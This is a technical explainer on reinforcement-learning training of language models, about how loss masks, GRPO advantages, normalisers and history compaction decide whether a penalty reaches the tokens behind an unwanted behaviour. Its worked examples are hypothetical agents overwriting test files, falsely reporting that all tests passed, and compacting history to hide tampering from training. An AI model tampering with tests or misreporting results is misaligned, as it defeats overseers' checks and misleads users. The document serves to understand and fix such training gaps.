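# Loss masks and truncation that keep penalised tokens out of the policy gradient

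## What is a loss mask, and how does a penalty reach a token?

A loss mask is a sequence of zeros and ones, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Only tokens marked 1 count towards the loss, the number that training reduces. Developers of language models use loss masks in most kinds of training, usually for routine reasons. For example, a model that is learning to answer questions does not need to practise writing them.

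In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. Developers discourage an unwanted behaviour by lowering the score of any attempt that shows it, expecting the training update to make the tokens that carried out the behaviour less likely. If the mask is zero for those tokens, the low score does not directly reduce their probability, and the behaviour can survive training even though the scoring was right.

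### From a reward to an advantage

The model being trained is the *policy*. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. A *rollout* is one complete sampled attempt at a task, including any tool calls and their outputs. The *response* consists of the tokens that the policy sampled. A program or another model then gives the rollout a single number, the *reward*. A *penalty* is a reduction in that reward for an unwanted behaviour, and the *penalised span* is the run of tokens in which the policy carries out that behaviour.

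Verma (2026) describes the procedure as a loop in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs that failed on small budgets. The software draws a batch of prompts, has the policy generate several rollouts for each, and records every token's probability during generation. It scores the rollouts, compares each with the others for the same prompt, and updates the policy's weights. The updated policy then generates the next batch of rollouts.

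Suppose a model is asked to fix a bug, and each response earns a reward of 1 if the program's tests pass. Three out of four responses fix the bug. The fourth overwrites the test file so that the tests pass regardless of what the program does, and a monitor catches this and sets the reward to −1. The penalised span is the command that overwrites the file, perhaps twenty tokens long.

Training aims to raise the expected reward, J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where θ stands for the policy's parameters, τ for a rollout and R(τ) for its reward. The parameters enter this expression only through the probability p(τ) of producing each rollout, and nobody can sum over all possible rollouts. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard way round this. Because ∇p = p · ∇log p, the gradient of J equals the average of R(τ) · ∇log p(τ) over sampled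 rollouts, and sampling is something a computer can do. The logarithm also turns p(τ), a long product, into a sum. Terms for the prompt and for the environment's replies do not depend on θ and drop out, which leaves

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | everything before yₜ) ]

where π is the policy and yₜ is the token it chose at step t. So the reward acts on the policy only as a multiplier on the gradients of individual tokens' log-probabilities. It has no other way in.

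Using raw rewards as multipliers makes the gradient noisy. If every reward in a batch is positive, the update raises the probability of every sampled token, though it raises bad ones less than good ones. Practitioners therefore subtract a *baseline*, a reference reward, from each reward. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token makes the gradient less noisy without changing its expected value. The expected value stays the same because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. The result of the subtraction is the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse than the baseline the rollout scored. When the advantage is negative, the update lowers the probability of the sampled tokens.

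Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, gets its baseline from the other attempts. It samples a group of G responses to one prompt and computes

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

for response i with reward rᵢ. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, stress that all tokens of a response share this one number. Nothing in it marks where in the response the misbehaviour took place. The twenty tokens that overwrite the test file get the same advantage as the harmless tokens that opened the file to read it, and training has to sort the two apart over many samples.

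### The masked loss

Put together, the loss that the software minimises is

L(θ) = −(1/Z) · Σᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ · Aᵢ · log π(yᵢₜ | everything before yᵢₜ)

The sums run over the responses i in the batch and the token positions t in each. The mask mᵢₜ is 0 or 1. The advantage Aᵢ sets the direction of the update and much of its size. The gradient reaches the model only through the log-probability. The normaliser Z is a count of responses or tokens that turns the sum into a kind of average. The minus sign is needed because optimisers minimise, while the aim is to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable. Lambert implements the core of this in three lines of code, multiplying the token log-probabilities by the mask before summing.

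Real implementations usually replace the log-probability with the *probability ratio* ρᵢₜ, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The ratio starts at 1 for fresh rollouts, and at that point the gradient is the same as before. They also add clipping, which switches off a token's gradient once its ratio has moved past a set bound in the direction the advantage favours. Everything that finally multiplies the gradient of one token's log-probability can go into a single number, the *loss coefficient*:

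cᵢₜ = mᵢₜ · Aᵢ · ρᵢₜ · kᵢₜ / Z

with kᵢₜ equal to 0 where clipping has switched the gradient off and 1 elsewhere. A positive coefficient raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it.

Since the coefficient is a product, one zero is enough to cancel it. Direct pressure on a token requires that

- its mask is 1,
- its advantage is not zero, and
- clipping has not switched off its gradient.

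A penalty lowers a token's probability only if the advantage is also negative, which the penalty does not guarantee. Suppose three responses fail the task and earn 0, while a fourth solves it by a forbidden shortcut and keeps 0.5 after a deduction of 0.5. The group mean is 0.125, so the shortcut still has a positive advantage and the update reinforces it.

### A masked token is still read as context

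The same software also uses an *attention mask*, which controls which earlier tokens the model can use when it predicts the next one. It is independent of the loss mask, which controls which predictions count toward the loss. The model can normally still use a token with a 0 in the loss mask when it predicts later tokens.

In *Selective Rollout* (2026), a paper on training agents, the software feeds the whole sequence of prompt, observations and actions through the policy in one pass, under an attention mask that only stops each position from attending to later ones. The pass produces a prediction at every position, but the software uses only the log-probabilities at the action tokens. *ReToolSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a model that learns to query databases. Rows that the database returns stay in the context because later steps depend on them, but they enter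 neither the probability ratio nor the loss. Gradients from later tokens still pass back through the model's processing of the masked rows, so training can change how the policy reacts to a text without teaching it to write that text.

The reward can also depend on tokens that the loss mask excludes. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately used this to train models on mathematics without an answer key. They rewarded each response according to how many others in its group reached the same final answer. Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse, with the model giving the same answer to whole batches of different questions. Ye and colleagues still computed rewards from the final answers but set the mask to 0 over the answer tokens, so no update could directly make a popular answer more likely. Training stayed stable. On Qwen2.5-7B, their method averaged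 43.25% across nine benchmarks, against 41.42% for plain majority voting and 43.90% for training with the true answers. They also changed the reward, so these averages do not isolate the effect of the mask. Ye and colleagues wanted the tokens that determined the reward to be exempt from its direct effect, but with a penalty this would be a failure, because the update would not directly discourage the tokens that caused the penalty.

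### Four responses, one penalty

In the bug-fixing example, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the mean is 0.5. The squared differences from the mean are 0.25 three times and 2.25 once. Their average is 0.75, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.866. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by 0.866 gives the advantages. In the last two columns, the mask covers the whole fourth response.

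| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Mask | Mask × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixes the bug | 1 | 0.5 | 0.577 | 1 | 0.577 |
| 2, fixes the bug | 1 | 0.5 | 0.577 | 1 | 0.577 |
| 3, fixes the bug | 1 | 0.5 | 0.577 | 1 | 0.577 |
| 4, overwrites the tests | −1 | −1.5 | −1.732 | 0 | 0 |

The monitor caught the behaviour, the reward function applied the penalty, and GRPO correctly computed an advantage of −1.732, three times the magnitude of any other in the group. The loss mask then multiplied it by zero, so the penalty never reached the policy gradient. Anyone who looks only at the logged rewards and advantages will think the penalty is working.

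NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* documents this behaviour in an optional setting, overlong filtering, which masks responses cut off at the length limit. These responses add 0 to the gradient but still count when the software computes the reward baseline. If the software had dropped the fourth response before taking the mean, the other three would have had equal rewards and the group would have produced no update. Because the fourth response stays in the baseline, the other three still get their advantage of +0.577. The penalty affects this update only through that upward push on their tokens.

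A harsher penalty would not help. Huang and colleagues give a closed form for groups with two reward values: if k of G responses get the higher one, their advantage is √((G−k)/k), and the advantage of the rest is −√(k/(G−k)). With G = 4 and k = 3, that again gives 0.577 and −1.732. The formula does not depend on the size of the rewards. Replacing a reward of −1 with −100 leaves all four advantages the same, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor as the gap between the rewards. If test-tampering persists after training, raising the penalty therefore changes nothing in such a group, with or without a mask.

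(The exact figures depend on a detail of the code. Lambert's sample implementation uses a library function that by default divides by G−1 instead of G when it computes the standard deviation. The result is then 1.0 and the advantages are 0.5 and −1.5. The signs, and the effect of the mask, stay the same.)

A mask can also cover just the twenty tokens of the penalised span and leave the rest of the response at 1. The advantage of −1.732 then applies to the reasoning before the command and to whatever follows it, but not to the command itself. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that play several roles, derives the difference between the masked and unmasked updates and shows that masking changes what the training optimises, rather than just adding noise. The difference vanishes only if the removed tokens are uncorrelated with the advantage. A penalised span is close to the worst case for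 that condition, because those tokens are the reason the response got its low advantage.

### When the whole group gets the same reward

If every response in a group earns the same reward, each reward minus the group's mean is zero. Every advantage is then zero, so no token in the group contributes to the policy gradient.

This means that if all four responses overwrite the tests and all four get −1, the update does nothing to discourage overwriting them. GRPO needs at least one response in the group that behaves differently. Groups in which every response gets the same reward are common, at least where the reward mostly depends on getting the task right. Kakkar and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per question from a 31-billion-parameter model and found that typically only 1 to 15 of the 192 groups attempted at each step had any variation in reward. Verma recounts a run on hard competition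 mathematics in which 70% of steps showed zero reward and zero loss. The team thought the run was broken and had written the order to stop it, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

### How the normaliser changes the size of the push

The normaliser Z affects how strongly the gradient acts on a short span inside a long response, but it cannot restore a term that the mask has removed. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a popular open-source implementation, describes three conventions for Z. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each response and then over responses, so Z is G times the response's own length. Two variants differ: DAPO divides by the total number of tokens, and Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, for which the manual recommends the maximum response length (times G).

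Suppose the three honest responses are 200 tokens each and the generation limit is 4,000 tokens. The table gives the loss coefficient of one unmasked token in the penalised span, for a short and a long version of the fourth response.

| What Z counts | Fourth response has 200 tokens | Fourth response has 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Each response's own length, times 4 | −0.00217 | −0.00022 |
| All tokens in the group | −0.00217 | −0.00067 |
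| A constant, 4 × 4,000 | −0.00011 | −0.00011 |

The useful comparison is along each row, since a higher learning rate can offset the constant's small values. Under per-response averaging, a response ten times as long gets a push one tenth as strong on each token. Each token of the honest responses gets +0.577/800, or +0.00072. So the command that overwrites the tests gets less than a third of their push per token, even though its advantage is three times as large. In the middle row the drop is milder, and it would almost disappear in a batch with hundreds of other responses, because one response hardly changes the total.

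*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which trains a vision model to find every object in a crowded image, derives the same ratio in general form. Under per-response averaging, the per-token gradients of two responses differ by the inverse ratio of their lengths. The paper corrects this by dividing by the constant instead of the response length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that short responses gain most among correct ones and long responses lose least among incorrect ones, which gives the policy an incentive to make its incorrect responses long. The same paper considers the effect on ordinary GRPO fairly small, since pushes from good and bad responses roughly balance within a step.

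Counting every token equally also has a drawback, which Huang and colleagues call sign-length coupling. Whichever group of responses has more tokens, above-average or below-average, dominates the update. In the example with the 2,000-token response, the total downward weight is 2,000 × 1.732 = 3,464 and the total upward weight is 600 × 0.577 = 346, a ratio of ten to one. Per-response averaging would have made them equal. Huang and colleagues propose averaging the tokens of above-average and below-average responses separately, then combining the two averages. When they trained two small models on mathematics, no rule was best in every case. Their own gave the best final accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B on one dataset (46.95%, against 44.81% for per-response and 43.60% for per-token averaging), while per-token averaging reached the highest peak accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the other. They measured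 accuracy in mathematics and coding, so their results don't show which normaliser best suppresses a penalised behaviour.

The mask also affects Z. In Lambert's code, the per-response average divides by the number of *unmasked* tokens, so masking part of a response increases the weight on each remaining token. If 1,500 positions of the 2,000-token rollout hold tool output with a mask of 0, the remaining 500 tokens each get −1.732/(4 × 500), or −0.00087, four times the figure in the table. If the mask covers the penalised span by mistake, the tokens around it get a slightly larger share of the penalty.

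## Why are prompts and tool outputs left out of the loss, and when does that hide a behaviour?

Training software normally sets the loss mask to 0 over the prompt and everything a tool returns, because the policy did not choose those tokens. This is usually right, and the policy can still be penalised for the tokens it wrote that caused a bad tool result. But masking can hide a behaviour when a prompt or tool output contains text the model wrote earlier. That text is masked too, because the mask depends on how text entered the rollout, regardless of who wrote it.

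### Splitting up the probability of a rollout

A rollout with tools consists of a prompt x, followed by actions and observations in turn: a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on. An action is a run of tokens that the policy samples, such as some reasoning and a command. An observation is the text that the environment sends back. If hₖ stands for everything before action k, the probability of the whole rollout is

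p(τ) = p(x) · Πₖ π(aₖ | hₖ) · P(oₖ | hₖ, aₖ)

where P describes how the environment responds. Taking the logarithm gives

log p(τ) = log p(x) + Σₖ log π(aₖ | hₖ) + Σₖ log P(oₖ | hₖ, aₖ)

The policy's weights don't affect what a compiler outputs for a given program or which prompts the developers put in the dataset, so the first and last terms have a gradient of zero. Only Σₖ ∇log π(aₖ | hₖ) remains, so a mask of 1 on action tokens and 0 on all others gives the exact policy gradient.

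Without the mask, the software would also use π(oₖ | hₖ, aₖ), the probability the policy would assign to the observation if it were generating the text itself. That probability depends on the weights, but it isn't in the formula above. Shen and colleagues conclude that giving gradient credit to observation tokens violates the derivation, and they exclude these tokens from the probability ratio and from the KL term, which keeps the policy close to a reference model.

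Masking the prompt matters less in GRPO. All responses in a group share one prompt and their advantages sum to zero, so on fresh rollouts the gradients from an unmasked prompt would cancel out. The exception is when the software averages the loss over each response's own length, which weights the copies of the prompt differently.

### A penalty for a bad result still reaches the tool call

Suppose an agent can free disk space with either of two commands and picks each with probability 0.5. The first command deletes a user's files in 80% of cases and the second in 10%. A monitor reads the tool output and subtracts 1 from the reward whenever files are missing. The expected rewards are −0.8 and −0.1.

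The policy turns each command's score, its *logit*, into a probability p. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the first command's logit is p(1−p) times the difference between the two expected rewards, or 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.7) = −0.175. Training makes the first command less likely, even though the evidence of the damage is only in masked text. The tool output affects the reward and therefore the advantage, which multiplies the gradient of the command's tokens.

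### Experiments with the mask removed

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions using a search engine, masking the retrieved passages from the loss, then repeated the training without the mask. Both runs used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older relative of GRPO that gets its baseline from a second network. Without the mask, the average share of exactly correct answers across seven question-answering datasets fell from 43.1% to 34.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 30.3% to 26.2% for Qwen2.5-3B. The smaller model did slightly better without the mask on two datasets, Musique (5.3% against 4.9%) and Bamboogle (10.4% against 8.8%).

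*ZeroSearch* (2025), which uses a language model to simulate the search engine, reports a smaller difference in the same direction. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 36.1% with the mask and 34.5% without it.

One likely reason for leaving tool outputs out of the loss is that training on them can be unstable. *VerlTool* (2025) notes that observation tokens are off-policy, meaning that the model being trained didn't generate them. *Selective Rollout* reports large spikes in the size of the gradient when the environment returned unexpected text, but gives no figures. Such spikes are plausible because the push on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the policy gave the token. A policy mostly samples tokens with a high p, so most pushes on its own text are small. For a token from a random file name with a probability of 0.001, 1 − p is 0.999, and a tool can return hundreds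 of such tokens in a row.

These comparisons are good evidence for masking text from outside the model. They measured question-answering accuracy and training stability, so they provide little evidence about penalised behaviour.

### When the masked words are the model's own

The derivation assumed that the environment's responses do not depend on the weights being trained. That holds for a search engine, but not for a sub-agent or simulated user that runs on those weights. The third term then has a gradient too, and a mask of 0 drops it. Even if the environment's weights are fixed, text the policy wrote earlier can come back as input. It then matters whether the original text gets a gradient anywhere.

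| Masked text | Where training acts on the original writing |
|---|---|
| A file that the policy wrote and later displays | In the same rollout, at the command that wrote the file |
| A report from a sub-agent run by the same model | In another rollout, the sub-agent's own, if developers train on it; otherwise nowhere |
| A message from a simulated user played by the same model | Nowhere, unless developers also train the user's side as a rollout of its own |
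| Search results that the policy makes up | Nowhere |
| Notes from an earlier session | In another rollout, if the earlier session was part of training; otherwise nowhere |
| A prefilled opening of the response | Nowhere as a rule; in another rollout if it comes from an earlier training response |
| An inserted sentence, such as an order to stop thinking | Nowhere, since the policy never sampled it |

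Masking the contents of a file that the policy wrote and later reads back usually does little harm, because the policy first wrote the text inside a command, where its tokens have a mask of 1. Similarly, if the policy writes a script that prints a fake success message, the printed message has a mask of 0, but the line of code that prints it has a mask of 1.

Whether a penalty reaches a sub-agent's tokens depends on the training set-up. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a research system in which a main agent sends out several sub-agents in parallel. The update covers both roles and divides the team's advantage according to how much each sub-agent's report contributed. A penalty can therefore reach a sub-agent that made something up, but its strength depends on how much of the result is attributed to that sub-agent's report. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems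 through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes a staged procedure for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in which the sub-agents are first frozen and later trained jointly with the main agent. While they are frozen, a penalty can change how the main agent briefs them and uses their reports, but not what they write.

Masking can also hide a behaviour when the model simulates the user. Suppose the model plays both the assistant and the user, and in the user's role it writes "yes, go ahead and delete everything". The assistant then deletes everything, and a monitor penalises the rollout. If training covers only the assistant's turns, the penalty doesn't directly discourage the model from inventing the permission. Because both roles share the same weights, invented permissions can still become more or less common, but nothing in the loss controls which.

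**Made-up search results** are the clearest case, because the policy samples them itself. *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to answer questions without a search engine. The model writes a query, the "retrieved" information and an answer from memory, all in one generation. Fan and colleagues mask the information block as if it had come from outside, and they report that this helps. But these tokens belong to the policy's term in the factorisation, so masking them changes what the training optimises. If a developer penalised invented facts in such a system, the tokens that state those facts would be exempt from the penalty.

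*R-Search* (2025) instead chooses what to mask by whether the policy generated the text. It masks the documents that a real search engine returns, but trains on the evidence that the model writes after reading them.

**Notes from an earlier session** can get a gradient and still escape the penalty. The earlier session has its own reward, and training may have used it long before anyone found out that a note was false. (Compaction, where a summary replaces earlier turns of a long rollout, can separate a text from its original in a similar way.)

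**Prefilled text** is text that developers place at the start of a response for the policy to continue. To study a rare behaviour, they might start each response with the first half of a recorded lie. Penalties then act only on the continuation. The policy can learn to correct itself halfway through a lie, but the penalties don't directly lower its probability of starting one.

Inserted sentences are a harder case because developers sometimes want the model to learn them. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason more briefly. Their software cuts a chain of reasoning short, inserts a first-person statement that there is enough information to answer, and lets the model finish. The reward favours short correct responses.

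Han and colleagues keep the inserted sentence in the loss. They argue that this does little harm to stability, because the sentence is much shorter than the reasoning before it and because clipping limits extreme updates. The first reason is sound for a short sentence, but the second is weaker, because clipping does nothing on the first update after sampling, when every probability ratio is still 1. Keeping the sentence in the loss also serves their aim of making the model more likely to stop by itself when a shortened response does well. With a negative advantage, however, it would discourage a sentence that the policy did not generate.

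The code for *Search-R1* also inserts a line in the model's voice when the model neither searches nor answers, saying that its action was incorrect and that it will rethink. Jin and colleagues define the mask as 1 for generated tokens and 0 for retrieved ones, which doesn't cover this line because it was neither generated by the model nor retrieved.

### A false test report, written and read back

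Suppose an agent has to fix a bug and record the test results in a file. Three of the 42 tests fail. The agent writes in report.md that all 42 passed, displays the file, and tells the user that everything works. A monitor detects the lie and sets the reward to −1. The other three rollouts in the group are honest and earn 1, so this one has an advantage of −1.732.

| Span | Source | Mask | Advantage | Mask × advantage |
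|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Developers | 0 | −1.732 | 0 |
| Command that runs the tests | Policy | 1 | −1.732 | −1.732 |
| "3 of 42 tests failed" | Test program | 0 | −1.732 | 0 |
| Command that writes "42 of 42 tests passed" to report.md | Policy | 1 | −1.732 | −1.732 |
| Command that displays report.md | Policy | 1 | −1.732 | −1.732 |
| "42 of 42 tests passed" | Tool output, copied from the policy's text | 0 | −1.732 | 0 |
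| Final message that repeats the claim | Policy | 1 | −1.732 | −1.732 |

Before the final message, the false sentence appears in the rollout twice, once when the policy writes it to the file and once when the tool displays the file. The penalty reaches the copy the policy wrote, so the mask of 0 on the displayed copy need not alarm an auditor. The penalty also reaches the harmless commands that run the tests and display the file. Honest rollouts contain those commands too, with a positive advantage, so most of that effect should cancel over many samples.

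If an earlier session wrote report.md instead, this rollout doesn't include the command that wrote the false sentence. The sentence appears only as tool output, which has a mask of 0. The full −1.732 applies to the command that displays the report and to the message that passes it on. Training therefore discourages reading or believing the report, which may be useful if the policy learns to run the tests again, but it doesn't directly discourage making up the result. The earlier session may even have encouraged that. If it ended with a reward of 1 because nobody had checked the report yet, and others in its group scored lower, the false sentence got a positive advantage.

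The same holds if a frozen sub-agent wrote the report, except that its writing then gets no gradient at all.

### Training on the environment's tokens as well

Some researchers have recently argued against leaving observations out of training altogether. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained agents that work in a computer terminal. Often fewer than 15% of their Qwen3-8B rollouts solved the task, and a group in which every rollout fails gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Yet each failed rollout still records how the terminal responded to every command. ECHO adds a second loss for this:

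L = L_GRPO(action tokens) + λ · L_Env(terminal output)

L_Env is the ordinary next-token cross-entropy loss. It sums −log π over the output tokens and divides by the length of the observations, with no reward or advantage term. Both losses use the same pass through the model, each with its own mask.

On TerminalBench-2.0, which has 89 terminal tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 2.70% of attempts with plain GRPO and 5.17% with ECHO. Qwen3-14B rose from 5.17% to 10.79%. With five attempts per task, that is an increase from 12 successes to 23 for the 8B model and from 23 to 48 for the 14B model. A model first trained on expert demonstrations rose only from 7.64% to 7.87%, though it improved clearly on easier tasks.

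Shrivastava and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.05. At 0.1 the policy stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into rollouts whose output was easy to predict and useless.

They also tried switching off the GRPO loss, which left no action tokens in the loss. Starting from a model already trained with ECHO, they continued for up to 100 steps on the prediction loss alone. Success on a set of Python scripting tasks rose by up to 10.0 percentage points after they filtered out rollouts with malformed tool calls. On another benchmark it fell by 3.9 points. Training only on observations can therefore change how a policy acts, for better or worse.

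In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) retested ECHO on models already trained on 50,000 recorded rollouts. With Qwen3-8B, ECHO succeeded in 9.6% of single attempts, compared with 12.3% for plain GRPO, but it solved more tasks at least once in 16 attempts (25.8% against 23.6%). These results, and the small gain that Shrivastava and colleagues found after expert demonstrations, suggest that ECHO's large gains are mostly for models with little experience of terminals.

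Zhang and colleagues unmask observations during supervised fine-tuning, then run ordinary GRPO. This gave Qwen3-4B a single-attempt success rate of 7.2% after GRPO, compared with 5.6% when they had fine-tuned it on actions alone. For Qwen3-8B, unmasking lowered the single-attempt rate (11.0% against 12.3%) but raised the rate with 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). They also found that fine-tuning on actions alone left models worse at predicting terminal output than before, so the usual mask has a drawback, though the best way to avoid it is unclear.

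In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) present PaW, which also trains one model on both kinds of token during reinforcement learning but uses a different prediction loss. Tool outputs contain product names, IDs and random strings that nobody could predict, and cross-entropy gives these tokens the largest gradients. PaW replaces −log p with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. This shrinks the gradient on the token's logit from 1 − p to p(1 − p), or from 0.99 to 0.0099 when p = 0.01. PaW also leaves out tokens that the model already predicts with a probability above 0.2.

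With Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO alone solved 70.0% of household tasks in the text game ALFWorld and 60.6% of tasks in the simulated shop WebShop. PaW raised this to 77.9% and 68.6%. Replacing PaW's loss with cross-entropy gave 68.5% and 57.2%, which is worse than GRPO alone. When Lu and colleagues paired actions with the wrong observations, most of the gain disappeared (72.2% and 61.2%), and using random target tokens removed almost all of it. The benefit therefore comes mainly from learning what each action leads to.

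*ObsSpec* (2026) trains a separate model to predict observations from the same rollouts and uses the reward to update only the policy.

### Why nobody should spread a penalty over observations

All of these methods train the model to predict observations. A prediction loss always makes the true output more likely, even in failed rollouts. This makes sense because the terminal did produce that output, whether or not the agent behaved well. A penalty would make the true output less likely. *EviRover* (2026) describes how a negative advantage lowers a sampled token's logit relative to the competing tokens and moves probability to them.

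Suppose the agent runs the tests and the output begins with the number of failures, 3. The policy had given 3 a probability of 0.6, 0 a probability of 0.3, and all other tokens a combined 0.1. The table shows the push on the logits before any weighting or averaging.

| Next token | Probability | Push from cross-entropy | Push from an advantage of −1.732 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (what the terminal returned) | 0.6 | +0.40 | −0.69 |
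| 0 | 0.3 | −0.30 | +0.52 |
| All others together | 0.1 | −0.10 | +0.17 |

The penalty would teach the model to predict that the tests did not fail, because the most plausible wrong answer gains the largest share of the probability taken from the correct one. If the agent were penalised for lying about these tests, the update would make its predictions about them less accurate. The update would also have no natural stopping point, because the penalty's loss, 1.732 · log p, falls without limit as p approaches 0, whereas cross-entropy is lowest when the predictions match the environment.

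A prediction loss is safer for text from outside the model, but it treats text the model wrote and later reads back through a tool the same way. In the example of the false report, ECHO would raise the probability of "42 of 42 tests passed" where the tool displays it, while the penalty lowers the probability of the same words where the policy writes them. If the policy wrote the file in the same rollout, the increase should be small, since the words are already in the context and easy to predict. If the words came from an earlier session or a sub-agent, the increase could be large, and the model would be learning to expect false reports as ordinary tool output. It is an open question whether that makes the model more likely to write such reports, since the experiments with ECHO and PaW measured task success and prediction accuracy and did not include a penalised behaviour.

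## Which tokens of a long agent run stay in the loss after its history is rewritten?

Which tokens stay in the loss depends on whether the training software has kept the text the policy was reading when it sampled them. A long agent run can outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once, so the software shortens the history along the way. The simplest safe way to train on such a run is to use only the tokens sampled after the last change to the history, so a penalty for anything earlier has no direct effect. Other designs save the earlier versions of the history and train on the earlier tokens too, though some still leave out part of the run.

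In *WebCoder*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to build websites and measured 1,556 of its runs. The median run had 153 turns and, by their estimate, about 364,000 tokens, while a training sequence could hold 65,536. In 94.5% of runs, the text the model wrote was too long to fit by itself.

### Four ways to rewrite a history

**Compaction** replaces earlier turns with a summary. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version for coding agents. When the context has room for fewer than 10,240 more tokens, the software prompts the policy to summarise the work so far. The agent then continues in a new context containing the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns. This can happen up to three times in a run.

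**Stripping** deletes the reasoning that a model wrote before its earlier actions. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) gives the example of a setting in Z.ai's models that removes the reasoning from every turn but the last.

**Sub-agent summaries** have a similar effect. A sub-agent produces a long trace, and the main agent only ever sees a short report of it.

**Dropping old tokens** happens after the run, when a sequence exceeds the training budget. WebCoder's software keeps only the most recent 65,536 tokens of such a sequence.

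### Why the tokens no longer match their context

In an ordinary run, each turn only appends text, so one pass over the finished sequence gives every token's probability in the context in which the policy sampled it. After the history is rewritten, no single sequence preserves that context for every token.

Suppose an agent reads a configuration file, overwrites the test file, and then replaces its history with a summary. The summary leaves out the configuration file's contents, so the agent opens that file again. If the software trains on the text that remains at the end of the run, the command that overwrote the tests is missing and cannot contribute to the gradient.

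If the software instead trains on the full transcript, that command is in the loss again, but the later tokens are evaluated in a different context from the one in which they were generated. The policy might open the configuration file with probability 0.6 when it sees only the summary, but with probability 0.05 when the file's contents are still in its context. The probability ratio is then 0.05/0.6, or about 0.083, even though the weights have not changed. Clipping usually removes the gradient of a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below about 0.8, so the change in context alone would keep the penalty from affecting the command that opens the file.

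Stripping out reasoning causes the same mismatch, because a command can look improbable without the reasoning that led to it. Dropping old tokens also causes it, because the remaining tokens lose the beginning of their context. WebCoder's software recomputes the sampling policy's probabilities on the shortened sequence. That brings the ratio back to 1, but the update still acts on predictions in a context the policy never had when sampling. With a sub-agent, the main agent's sequence never contained the trace.

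### The freeze rule

Hugging Face's May 2026 article argues that the training objective is undefined once a run's history has been edited. As a workaround, it recommends finding the last edit, treating everything up to and including it as prompt, and training only on what follows. This applies to any kind of rewrite.

The rule is sound for the tokens it keeps, because the policy sampled them with the rewritten history as context. According to the article, the drawback is that a run with regular rewrites can leave only a few hundred tokens out of tens of thousands to train on.

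Suppose the policy samples 40,000 tokens in a run. It overwrites the test file at token 12,000, and the last history rewrite comes at token 38,500. A monitor catches the tampering, and the run gets the advantage of −1.732 from the earlier examples. The freeze rule leaves only the 1,500 tokens after the last rewrite in the loss, or 3.75% of the total. The command that overwrote the tests has a mask of 0 and gets no direct gradient, and neither does any summary the policy used to conceal it.

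The penalty still applies to the tokens that stay in the loss. If the software averages over the unmasked tokens of each response, each of the last 1,500 tokens gets −1.732/(4 × 1,500), or −0.00029, about 27 times what it would get if all 40,000 tokens counted. In those tokens, the model might tidy up some comments and tell the user that the tests pass. Training would then discourage the tidying and the false claim, but would not directly discourage the tampering.

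Some agents decide when to compact their history, so a policy could learn to compact after misbehaving. The freeze rule doesn't directly reinforce this, because the call that starts the compaction is also in the frozen part.

An earlier token can stay in the loss if the software saved the context in which the policy sampled it, because the probability ratio is then well defined. Hugging Face's argument that the objective is undefined holds for a single rewritten sequence.

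### Training on every segment

CompactionRL, from July 2026, does this by cutting a run into execution segments, which contain the agent's ordinary work, and summary segments. Each segment keeps its own context and gets the run's final reward. The command at token 12,000 in the example is therefore back in the loss.

The final reward may, however, affect the command at token 12,000 less than it affects later tokens. CompactionRL uses PPO, and the weight of the final reward shrinks by a factor of λ for each token that the policy generated afterwards. Li and colleagues set λ to 1 − 1/(1.5 · l), where l is the response length. With 28,000 tokens still to come after the command, the reward keeps a weight of about 0.63 if l is the whole 40,000 tokens, or about 0.15 if l is a single segment of 10,000 tokens.

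Li and colleagues also ran a version that kept compaction but masked the summary tokens. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with compaction on in every column.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Summaries masked | Summaries in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified | 59.8 | 64.5 | 66.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.3 | 21.7 | 26.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 50.5 | 54.5 | 56.0 |
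| GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 20.2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, training without any gradient on the summaries produced most of the gain, and the remaining differences are small for a sample of 200 tasks. On Terminal-Bench, masking the summaries removed nearly all of the gain.

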